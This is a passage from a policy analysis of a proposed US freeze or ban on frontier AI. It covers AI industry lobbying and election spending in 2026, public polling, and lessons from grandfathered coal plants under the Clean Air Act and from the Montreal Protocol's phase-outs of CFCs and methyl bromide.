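Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that such rules last longest when they also have a moral case behind them. He called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close. Under a freeze, safety campaigners would be the Baptists, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be the bootleggers, since nobody else could lawfully train a model to compete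 with theirs.

Both theories could be right about the same company, because a freeze contains several rules. OpenAI would have good reason to defend the limit on new training, which protects it from newcomers, and to oppose the limits on updating its own models. AI companies under a freeze might therefore help keep the ban in force while working to widen its exceptions.

A general withdrawal would leave no developer with a product that the ban protects, so all of them would gain from repeal. Sellers of older software and of small models below the legal limit might defend the law, but they have much less money. Withdrawal would remove a motive to weaken the ban from within, but the ban would also lose its richest potential supporters.

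### What the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Their filings add up to $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The watchdog Project On Government Oversight puts the total at about $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods.

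Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent more on lobbying than any other large technology company. The figure for Google below comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against money in politics, puts spending by Google's parent, Alphabet, at $5.3 million for the same quarter.

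| Company | Federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026 | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million (July–September) | Advertising |
| Google | $3.57 million (April–June) | Advertising |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million (July–September) | Chips |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million (July–September) | AI models |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million (July–September) | AI models |

The two model developers are catching up quickly. In the first quarter of the year, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The theory of industry pressure would predict that lobbying rises with sales, and the companies' sales did rise over the same months, but so did the threat of regulation. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, lists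 rules on releasing new models among the companies' main concerns after the government suspended Claude Fable 5. The spending figures don't show whether the companies lobbied more because they had more money or because they had more to fear from regulation.

Lobbying is very cheap for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic took in enough to cover its $2.11 million in lobbying about every 17 minutes. It could lose nine-tenths of its revenue and still pay for the same lobbyists. After a withdrawal, it could pay them from its cash for as long as it stayed solvent. Cutting off sales would therefore do little to limit lobbying, though it could limit more expensive activities such as national advertising.

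Companies must disclose which subjects they lobby on, but not which side they take. Anthropic's subjects included chip export controls and children's safety online, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). OpenAI discussed safety oversight and copyright. The Sanders–Casar bill appeared a week before the quarter ended, so the disclosures due in January will be the first to cover a full quarter in which companies could have lobbied on it.

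### Leading the Future and its targets

The AI industry spends much more on elections than on lobbying. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. Leading the Future, the main network of pro-industry super PACs, wants light federal regulation instead of differing state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

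OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the network $25 million between them. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. It also has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements about AI policy without naming its donors.

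Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the state's AI regulation law and then ran for Congress. It spent $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. Public First, a rival network that favours stricter regulation, spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Since Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, money alone can't explain his loss.

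The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not give again. A company's staff can evidently restrain its leaders' political spending, at least when the company needs its staff as much as AI companies do. Olson's theory doesn't account for this, because it treats the company as having a single interest.

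After the primaries, both networks mostly stayed out of close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal election records a few days before the vote. According to HR NEWS, it found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

### Races won and lost

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million over the whole campaign, and 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress, according to NDTV Profit. Two of the races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Many of these candidates were running in safe seats and would have won anyway, so the 85 per cent success rate is weak evidence that the spending changed the results.

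The network did much worse where the outcome was in doubt. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reporting by *WIRED*. The network's biggest failure was in South Carolina, where two linked committees spent $4.8 million to save the Republican senator Darline Graham. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes the race as the largest bet of its kind. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each.

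Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. The winners include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state AI law. Brad Carson, one of the network's founders, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although the network lost seven races, including one on which it had spent $15 million.

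Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits part of the victory to anger over data centres, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a rejection of the industry's donors. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Democrats also won races in which AI hardly featured. Industry money couldn't overcome a strong national swing, though the results don't show how much of that swing was about AI.

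Even winning candidates may disappoint their donors, who seem to have bought goodwill and access rather than votes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, but he later supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails.

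Access may be enough to stop a bill. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Trump could also veto a bill that passed. If a ban did become law, its opponents would need 60 votes to repeal it. They would find it easier to have Congress cut the new department's budget, or to influence the officials who set thresholds and grant licences. Those officials would have many decisions to make under a freeze and fewer under a withdrawal, especially if the law names the models and allows no exceptions.

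### Whose money a withdrawal would stop

Much of the political money on the industry's side doesn't come from selling models. Meta reported quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion, nearly all of it from advertising (Meta, 2026), and would keep most of that income if every chatbot were withdrawn. In 2025 it launched its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to oppose state regulation of AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Meta could still fund the super PAC after a withdrawal.

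If today's models were withdrawn, Nvidia would sell fewer chips but could still afford lobbyists. Andreessen and Horowitz would lose money on their AI investments but keep the rest of their wealth. Miller and colleagues put the two men's political giving in this election cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, according to NDTV Profit, for reasons that went well beyond AI. Brockman's fortune probably depends more on OpenAI's future than the others' do, so a withdrawal might reduce his giving the most.

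The large contribution most closely tied to model sales went to supporters of AI regulation. Public First Action, part of the Public First network, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). It is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's contribution came from customers' or investors' money, because the company's costs exceeded its revenue in the first half of 2026. But if withdrawing today's models ruined Anthropic, the campaign for AI regulation would lose its largest known funder, while Meta and the venture capitalists could spend as before.

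Anthropic might stop funding Public First if the regulation threatened its own business. Its donations so far have supported stricter rules for companies that keep building AI. Still, the pattern weakens the claim that drafters can cut off their opponents' funding by taking products off the market. Withdrawal would reduce some opponents' income, but it would give all of them more reason to fight the ban.

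### Whether support for regulation would extend to a ban

The companies have supported some restrictions. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter Wiener bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By September 2026 OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Dario Amodei published an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman agreed with him.

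On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, supervision by their boards and outside audits. Trump called the promises morally binding, but the accord is voluntary.

These positions fit Stigler's theory fairly well. A large developer can pay for audits and safety plans more easily than a small one. A national law can also replace stricter state laws, which is what Leading the Future wants, so a company that asks for national rules may be hoping for mild ones. The companies may still be sincere. Several of their leaders warned about catastrophic risks before they had products to protect, and Anthropic has put about $40 million behind candidates who want to regulate it.

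OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which could matter a good deal for a ban. A court might treat an agreement between rival developers to slow down as a cartel, so they would probably need some protection of this kind first. The same protection could also help them avoid competing on price during a freeze, so a legislature that granted it should limit it to safety matters.

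Supporting a permanent ban would be a much larger step for the companies than supporting the measures above, all of which let them keep developing more capable models. A ban would end the growth their investors are paying for. The companies would more plausibly accept a temporary pause that applied to every developer and let them keep their current products.

A better test will come when Sanders and Casar reintroduce their bill. If a developer endorses it, or offers amendments that keep the prohibition intact, the case for treating protected companies as allies will look much stronger. Silence would be harder to interpret, because a company might privately welcome a freeze but say nothing to avoid upsetting its shareholders.

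### What pollsters have asked the public

Americans favour restraint when pollsters describe it in general terms. Gold's article on the first super PAC advertisements cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent wanted the government to keep safety and data-protection rules for AI, even if that meant slower progress. Slower progress takes nothing away from a person who is satisfied with today's ChatGPT, so the result is better evidence of support for freezing current models than for withdrawing them.

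The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence once it is proven safe and controllable, so it shows majority support for a prohibition now, but not for the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

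In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that 56 per cent of voters in exit polling called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, but HR NEWS says that voters don't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both can be true, since a voter can call several issues major factors. The exit polling also combined AI with data centres, so the 56 per cent may include people who worry about electricity bills but have no view on superintelligence.

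None of these questions is about giving up an AI tool the respondent already uses. Support for that could differ sharply from support for slower development. Pollsters could usefully describe a freeze to half their sample and a withdrawal to the other half, and report daily users' answers separately. They should also ask how long people would accept the restriction, because a user might accept a six-month suspension but reject a permanent one.

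Poll questions about a ban have become harder to word since Trump signed an executive order renaming AI "superintelligence". A respondent who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence could reasonably think the ban covers the chatbot on her phone. Pollsters would need to define the word in the question. If they didn't, opponents of a ban could exploit the confusion.

The midterms don't settle how users would react, because the industry was rarely defending a product that people feared losing. One of Leading the Future's first ads, for the Texas Republican Chris Gober, talked about technology investment and competition with China without mentioning AI directly. Under a withdrawal order, the same network could show a small business whose software had just stopped working. Under a freeze, it could complain only that the software wasn't improving, which is a much weaker message. Casar's promise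 that nobody would take away people's ChatGPT suggests that the bill's sponsors understand this difference.

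## Old coal plants under the US Clean Air Act

A freeze would grandfather today's AI models, much as legislators have grandfathered cars, buildings and factories. American coal power is among the best-studied cases of grandfathering. In the 1970s Congress set strict pollution limits for new power plants and largely exempted existing ones. Many of the old plants ran decades longer than Congress had expected.

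### How the exemption worked

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national emission standards for new plants. Large coal boilers begun after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain, per million British thermal units of heat. Only the states regulated existing plants, usually more leniently. Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, gives three reasons for the exemption: adding controls to an old plant costs more than building them into a new one, it seems unfair to change the rules after someone has invested, and owners of existing plants have more political influence than prospective owners of new ones.

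Congress expected the old plants to close on their own. Utilities built coal plants to last 30 to 40 years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). In the 1970s, Senator Howard Baker thought that most of the 200 coal plants then over twenty years old would close within 5 to 20 years (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, *Still your grandfather's boiler*, 2022).

In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process for new plants. Large new coal boilers had to remove up to 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust gas. The EPA estimated that a scrubber for a fairly small 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million. An old plant stayed exempt unless its owner modified it substantially and so increased its emissions. The Cato Institute's *New Source Review* points out that Congress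 never said what counted as substantial. The EPA mostly settled the matter in informal talks with each owner.

An owner who closed an old plant lost its exemption, so owners often had a financial reason to keep old plants running and to describe any upgrade as routine maintenance. By the early 1980s engineers could refurbish a worn plant well enough to keep it in regular service. By the late 1980s some of Duke Energy's plants were often or always out of order. The company would normally have scrapped them, but between 1988 and 2000 it replaced or redesigned parts of their boilers, at several times the original cost of the generating units. Over 40 per cent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still in use in 2018.

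### How much longer exempt plants ran

An old boiler might survive because it is exempt from New Source Review, or because it burns cheap coal from a nearby mine. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate the effect of the exemption by comparing exempt boilers with boilers subject to New Source Review, while allowing for age, size, the sulphur in local coal and each state's own pollution rules. It estimates that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of closing in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent. This implies that about 4 per cent of these boilers would have closed each year without the exemption and 1.6 per cent closed with it. If those rates held for 20 years, 72 of every 100 boilers would still be running with the exemption, compared with 44 without it.

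Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours (48 days) a year, because a plant with no scrubber is cheaper to run. The published study estimates the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 draft estimated it at $65 billion for 1998 alone, even though the draft found smaller effects on closures and running hours. The evidence that the exemption kept old boilers running is therefore much firmer than any estimate of what it cost society.

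The draft's account of how an exemption adds to pollution can be written roughly as:

Extra pollution = A × (e_old − e_new) + H × d

A is the extra hours old boilers run because they close later and are used more. An old boiler emits e_old of pollution per hour, and a new one emits e_new. H is the total hours old boilers run, and d is the extra pollution they emit per hour because their owners don't have to clean the exhaust. The formula assumes that people need a fixed amount of electricity, so a new boiler takes over whenever an old one stops.

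Heutel modelled how an owner decides each year whether to replace a boiler, which fuel to use, and whether to add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal. He fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, when owners could still burn coal, oil or gas. At the start, 87 per cent of the boilers were exempt from the 1970 standards. He then simulated three changes to the law in 1985.

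| Simulated change in 1985 | Effect on replacement of boilers | Sulphur dioxide by 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| End the exemption | 350 more in the first year | 60% lower |
| Make the limits on new boilers 10% stricter | About 40 fewer | 10% lower |
| Make the limits on new boilers 10% looser | About 50 more | 4% higher |

Stricter limits on new boilers made the exemption more valuable, so the owners of exempt boilers replaced fewer of them. Pollution fell anyway, because the boilers owners chose not to build would have burned coal.

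The 60 per cent figure depends heavily on how the model represents the law. Heutel treats the standards as a charge on pollution per unit of fuel, which is close to how they worked. If the charge is on total pollution instead, owners can pay less by running their plants less, and ending the exemption cuts sulphur dioxide by only about 5 per cent.

Economists call rules that depend on age "vintage differentiated regulation". In Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation*, the economist Robert Stavins claims that New Source Review made environmental quality worse. Most of the evidence here supports a weaker conclusion, that pollution fell by less than it would have under a rule that covered every plant.

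### Evidence of smaller effects and other causes

Some studies found that the exemption had little or no effect. Levinson, whose work Bialek and colleagues review, found no significant link between the exemption and the age of printing and paint factories. An early draft of *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) compared power plants in counties that met federal air standards with plants in counties that failed them. Generating units in counties with too much ozone were about three times as likely to close as similar units elsewhere, even though replacements there faced stricter rules, which should have kept old plants open longer. The exemption seemed to delay closures in states where most other counties also failed the standards, perhaps because owners had nowhere easier to build. Bushnell and Wolfram call this evidence suggestive.

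From 1998, almost every new fossil-fuel plant in the United States burned natural gas. Gas plants need no scrubbers, so exempting an old coal plant from fitting one gave it less of an advantage over its likely replacement. Utilities also had financial reasons to keep old plants. State regulators set the prices many utilities could charge, and some utilities complained that the permitted return was too low to justify any large investment.

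Plant owners also responded to the threat of losing the exemption. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, studied the years 1998 to 2002, when the EPA became much stricter about modifications. They compared vulnerable plants with plants that already had scrubbers and so had little to lose. Owners invested less in the vulnerable plants, but there was no discernible effect on emissions or on other inputs, such as fuel. The industry had warned of much worse, and the National Coal Council called New Source Review "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units". According to Bialek and colleagues' review, Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, found that plants cut their emissions when a suit against them became likely.

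### The fight over routine maintenance

The EPA's first major case against a power company concerned Wisconsin Electric, which planned to overhaul several coal units. The agency decided in 1988 that the work was not routine, and a court agreed in 1990. What counted as routine remained unclear for most of the following decade. According to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, two senators introduced bills in 1998 to end the exemption, and one bill would have given old plants ten years to comply, but Congress passed neither.

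On 3 November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities, and the EPA issued an order against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000) describes the suits as part of a continuing effort to cut pollution from existing plants. Some of the disputed work was 15 to 20 years old. The government wanted the owners to install modern controls or shut the plants at once, and to pay up to $27,500 per day for each violation. The owners said they had only replaced worn parts and that the EPA had changed its definition of maintenance without warning. Utility Dive reports that a former EPA official, Bruce Buckheit, later testified that his team had found 70 per cent of American coal plants breaking the rules. When most of an industry breaks a rule, either the owners are ignoring it or it is too vague,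 and here both were probably true.

Strict enforcement could also block improvements. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a design that used less fuel. A regional EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, because a more efficient plant might run more and pollute more. The company was eventually able to install the blades by agreeing not to generate more electricity than before.

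George W. Bush's administration tried to settle the question in the owners' favour. In August 2003 the EPA announced that it would treat any replacement work as routine if the work cost no more than 20 per cent of the plant's capital cost in one year. At that rate an owner could spend the full cost of a plant every five years without losing the exemption. The EPA Office of Inspector General criticised the change in *New Source Review Rule Change Harms EPA’s Ability to Enforce* (2004). Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, concede that the administration's policy encouraged some useful upgrades but argue that it discouraged others that owners would otherwise have made. A federal appeals court struck down the 20 per cent rule in 2006, before it had taken effect.

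A year later the Supreme Court decided *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy*, a case over Duke's rebuilt boilers. Duke argued that a plant was modified only if it polluted more per hour. The repairs had not raised the boilers' hourly pollution, but they allowed the boilers to run for more hours, so annual pollution could rise. A lower court had accepted the hourly test because the 1970 standards used it. The Supreme Court ruled that the EPA did not have to use the same test for New Source Review, which revived the government's case. Rabinowitsh, in *Bringing New Source Review Back*, regrets that judges were deciding clean air policy because the other branches had left the matter open. Duke settled in 2015, fifteen years after the government sued.

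Another case was just as slow. The government sued Ameren in 2011 over work at its Rush Island plant in Missouri. By the time the court ordered a remedy, the violations had put more than 162,000 tons of excess sulphur dioxide into the air, according to *United States of America v. Ameren Missouri* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2019).

Officials could also weaken the rule without changing the definition of a modification. In Donald Trump's first term, the EPA adopted a policy of no longer questioning an owner's forecast of how much a project would raise emissions. It would instead wait for five or ten years of real data before deciding whether to act, according to the *Regulatory Tracker* of Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program. The EPA also proposed to exempt efficiency upgrades at coal plants, but left this out of the final rule. At that time, four decades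 after the 1977 law, 22 per cent of coal plants still had no controls for sulphur emissions, according to EPA data cited in Legal Planet's *EPA’s Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms Sacrifices Agency’s Duty* (2019).

### What finally closed many plants

Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2007 to about a sixth in 2023, mainly because gas became cheap. Fracking pushed gas prices down after 2008, and gas plants replaced much of the coal generation. Wind and solar power also became cheaper, while demand for electricity hardly grew, so utilities could close old plants without building many new ones.

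The rules that helped most applied to plants of any age. From 1995 a trading scheme required each of the largest coal plants to hold a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted, whether or not it was exempt from New Source Review, and the scheme later covered nearly all the others. In 2012 the EPA set limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants that applied to existing plants, and some owners closed their oldest boilers rather than pay for the equipment. New Source Review did close a few plants directly, including Rush Island, which Ameren shut in 2024 instead of fitting scrubbers. But Bialek-Gregory and colleagues find that the exemption still had strong effects long after stricter policies were introduced, so the later rules only partly made up for it.

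### What carries over to frozen AI models

The exemption was valuable to owners of old coal plants because new competitors had to buy scrubbers. Under a treaty like MIRI's, new competitors could not lawfully train a frontier model at all, so an exempt model would be worth even more to its owner. Heutel's simulation suggests that the stricter the limit on new models, the longer providers would keep old ones on sale. In the 1970s, Congress wrongly assumed that owners would go on replacing their plants even though the law gave them a reason to stop. Legislators would repeat that mistake if they expected frozen models to disappear as quickly as GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT.

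AI models would raise similar disputes over modifications. A provider could borrow Duke's argument and say that its model is no better at answering a single request, even though a new harness lets it work unattended for days. Legislators would have to decide whether the law limits what a model can do in one answer or in total. The law should also count changes cumulatively. The 20 per cent rule would have let an owner rebuild a plant in yearly instalments, and MIRI's limit on each post-training run has the same weakness. The EU's test for a modified model would not help, because it ignores changes the original provider makes. If the regulator accepted a provider's forecast of what an update would do, as the EPA did with owners' forecasts, it might learn of a mistake only after the updated model had been in use for years.

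In a compromise like the Detroit Edison settlement, a regulator could let a provider retrain a faulty model if the new version is no more capable than the old one. This would be harder to enforce than a limit on a power plant, because no test measures a model's ability as exactly as a meter measures electricity.

The main complaint against the coal exemption is that it keeps old boilers running when cleaner ones could supply the same electricity. In the formula above, e_old is larger than e_new, so every extra hour from an old boiler does harm. A ban on superintelligence forbids the next frontier model, which would probably be more dangerous than the frozen one, so the complaint does not apply to most frozen models. It would apply if a developer could build an equally capable but more reliable model and the law forbade that too. Drafters could allow such one-for-one replacements if outside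 testers had compared the two versions.

Ending the exemption would also be more disruptive for frozen models than for old coal plants, because the models have no replacement. Without the old plants, the country would still have had electricity, though at a higher price. If legislators withdrew frozen models, the insurer could not buy the same service at any price.

Models also differ from power plants physically. An exempt boiler cannot be copied or run for more than the 8,760 hours in a year, but a provider can run a frozen model on ten times as many chips next year, so the exempt activity could keep growing unless the law capped it. Boilers also wear out, and each major repair gave the EPA a chance to impose modern standards. A freeze on models would never give regulators that chance by itself, because weights do not wear out and replacing the chips that run them does not change the model.

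A provider can switch off a model without demolishing anything, and can add many safeguards without retraining it. One of the main reasons for sparing old coal plants was the cost of fitting new equipment to them, and this reason doesn't apply to models where safeguards are cheap. A law could let frozen models keep running but require them to meet every later rule on filters, monitoring and access, much as the mercury limits applied to coal plants of any age.

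Nash and Revesz conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them. The simplest limit is an end date, such as the ten years in the 1998 bill. The Cato Institute warns that legislators will be tempted to extend any end date in return for political support. Extensions would be harder to grant if the law made them depend on new tests of each model, because legislators would have to defend the test results as well as the delay.

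## CFCs and methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, led to end dates for products already in wide use, whereas American law gave old coal plants an exemption with no end date. The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy ozone. So does methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for almost every purpose by 1996. They were supposed to give up methyl bromide in 2005, but California strawberry growers could still buy newly made supplies in 2016.

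### What the treaty restricted and what it left in use

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) ran the negotiations. The original text, in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), required industrial countries to hold their production and consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut both to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little of these CFCs got ten more years. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

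The treaty defines consumption in an unusual way:

Consumption = production + imports − exports

Running an old refrigerator or refilling it with recycled gas adds nothing to this total. The text also excludes chemicals already inside a manufactured product, so households could keep their refrigerators. MIRI's draft treaty similarly restricts making models but not using them. But once production ended, the stock of CFCs could only shrink, whereas the use of a frozen model could keep growing unless the law capped it.

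The negotiators based each country's quota on its levels in 1986, the year before they signed, so no company could gain a larger quota by raising its output during the talks. A country could also count the output of a factory still under construction, but only if it had contracted for the factory before the signing date and provided for it in national law before 1987. MIRI's draft has no such early cut-off.

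The cut to 50 per cent would also happen automatically. Stopping it required the agreement of two-thirds of the members voting, and those who agreed had to account for at least two-thirds of total consumption.

### Why DuPont accepted an end date

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest CFC producer, with more than half of US capacity in the mid-1970s. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, the company asked politicians to wait for better evidence and pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It endorsed international limits in 1986, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Shortly before the announcement, its chairman, Richard Heckert, had told the US Senate that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Centre for Public Impact's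 *The Montreal Protocol*.

DuPont said it changed its position because of the science. In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6 per cent in winter. Less than a week later, DuPont's management decided on a full phase-out of CFCs. The report explains the timing well, but not why the company had supported limits in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

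Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, emphasise commercial advantage. CFCs had become a poor business after the United States banned most aerosol uses in the 1970s. Producers had spare capacity, and prices after inflation stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research because customers wouldn't pay for them. It expected them to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs. A ban would force customers to switch, and only a few large companies had the skill and money to make the new chemicals.

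DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and it preferred a treaty that bound its European competitors too. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, which counts against some observers' suggestion that expiring patents explain the change. Smith also rules out new management as an explanation, because the same people ran the company throughout the shift.

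These explanations are compatible. The substitutes made a phase-out bearable, the prospect of regulation made some change likely, and the 1988 report determined the timing. DuPont's profits then fell short of its hopes. Electronics companies, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the replacements. But DuPont had expected a profit, which is enough for a company to support a ban.

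In 1986 it called for a freeze. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the producers saw this as the first step towards a phase-out, because customers in growing markets would not stay loyal to a product whose supply governments had capped. An AI freeze that fixed models' abilities but allowed unlimited use would not give customers that reason to leave.

*The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* also compares the treaty with climate policy, pointing out that CFCs were one of many chemicals their makers sold, whereas fossil-fuel companies would have little left without fossil fuels. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, resembles DuPont in this respect. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the fossil-fuel companies.

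### Leaks from old equipment and the illegal CFC-11

When DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, its largest customers worried about getting supplies to service billions of dollars' worth of existing equipment. Letting them keep this equipment and refill it with recycled gas made the end date easier to accept, but it also meant that old refrigerators and foam kept leaking CFCs for decades.

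Lickley, Solomon and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the CFCs still in equipment and foam could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years if they were left to leak. The same leaks would add as much to global warming as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly a quarter of the world's annual emissions. This harm is serious but limited, and Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, still credit the treaty with putting the ozone layer on course to recover.

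The leaks also made cheating harder to detect. By 2010 every member was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam. In 2018 Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported that the amount in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, which implies earlier emissions of around 50,000 tonnes a year. Much of that came from old foam and equipment, so the researchers first had to show that the increase wasn't just faster leakage, and it was too sudden for that. The gap between northern and southern concentrations had also widened, which pointed to a source in the Northern Hemisphere, and air samples from Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

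A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with weather models to trace the polluted air to its origin. They attributed about half of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators had meanwhile found foam makers who openly admitted using CFC-11. Some companies told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that 70 per cent or more of China's insulating products contained it, according to *The atmosphere is not following protocol* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen again.

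Detecting the new CFC-11 took about five years, even though the gas escapes into air that anyone can sample. A secret training run leaves no such trace, and a data centre that lawfully serves customers could hide one, much as emissions from old foam masked those from new CFC-11. The delay was tolerable under the treaty because ozone loss is gradual and the atmosphere slowly recovers. There may be no second chance after a breach of a superintelligence ban, so inspectors could not rely on finding violations years later.

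### Who asked for methyl bromide exemptions

Members added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992 and eventually set a 2005 phase-out date for rich countries. Its producers had no substitute to sell, so they had no reason to support a phase-out as DuPont had with CFCs. Producers also sat on the treaty's expert committee on methyl bromide, whose members argued bitterly about whether alternatives worked. In 1998 the committee reported alternatives for 95 per cent of uses.

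American law had set an earlier end date of 2001, which growers and the US Department of Agriculture opposed. The growers had a reasonable complaint, since foreign competitors would have kept the chemical longer. In October 1998 Congress barred the EPA from ending production before 2005, matching the treaty's deadline but going no further. A national AI ban would be similarly easy to postpone, but a treaty date would at least limit how far legislators could delay it without breaking an international promise.

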